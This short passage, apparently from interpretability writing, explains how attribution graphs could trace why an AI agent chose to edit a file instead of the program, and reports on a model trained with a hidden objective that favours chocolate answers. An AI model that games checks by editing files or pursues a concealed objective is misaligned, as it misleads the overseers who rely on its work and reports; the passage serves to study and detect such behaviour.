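An attribution graph becomes useful once the company has a specific decision to explain. The company could draw one for the token where the agent commits to editing the file instead of the program. Because the graph starts from the output rather than a list of suspected causes, it might reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. It could also show whether the suspected goal is the main cause or one of several.

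In the model with the hidden objective, suppressing the bias features changed the chocolate answer, although most of the answer's support in the graph came through other routes. A developer who removed the objective but left those routes in place could still end up with a model that favours chocolate.
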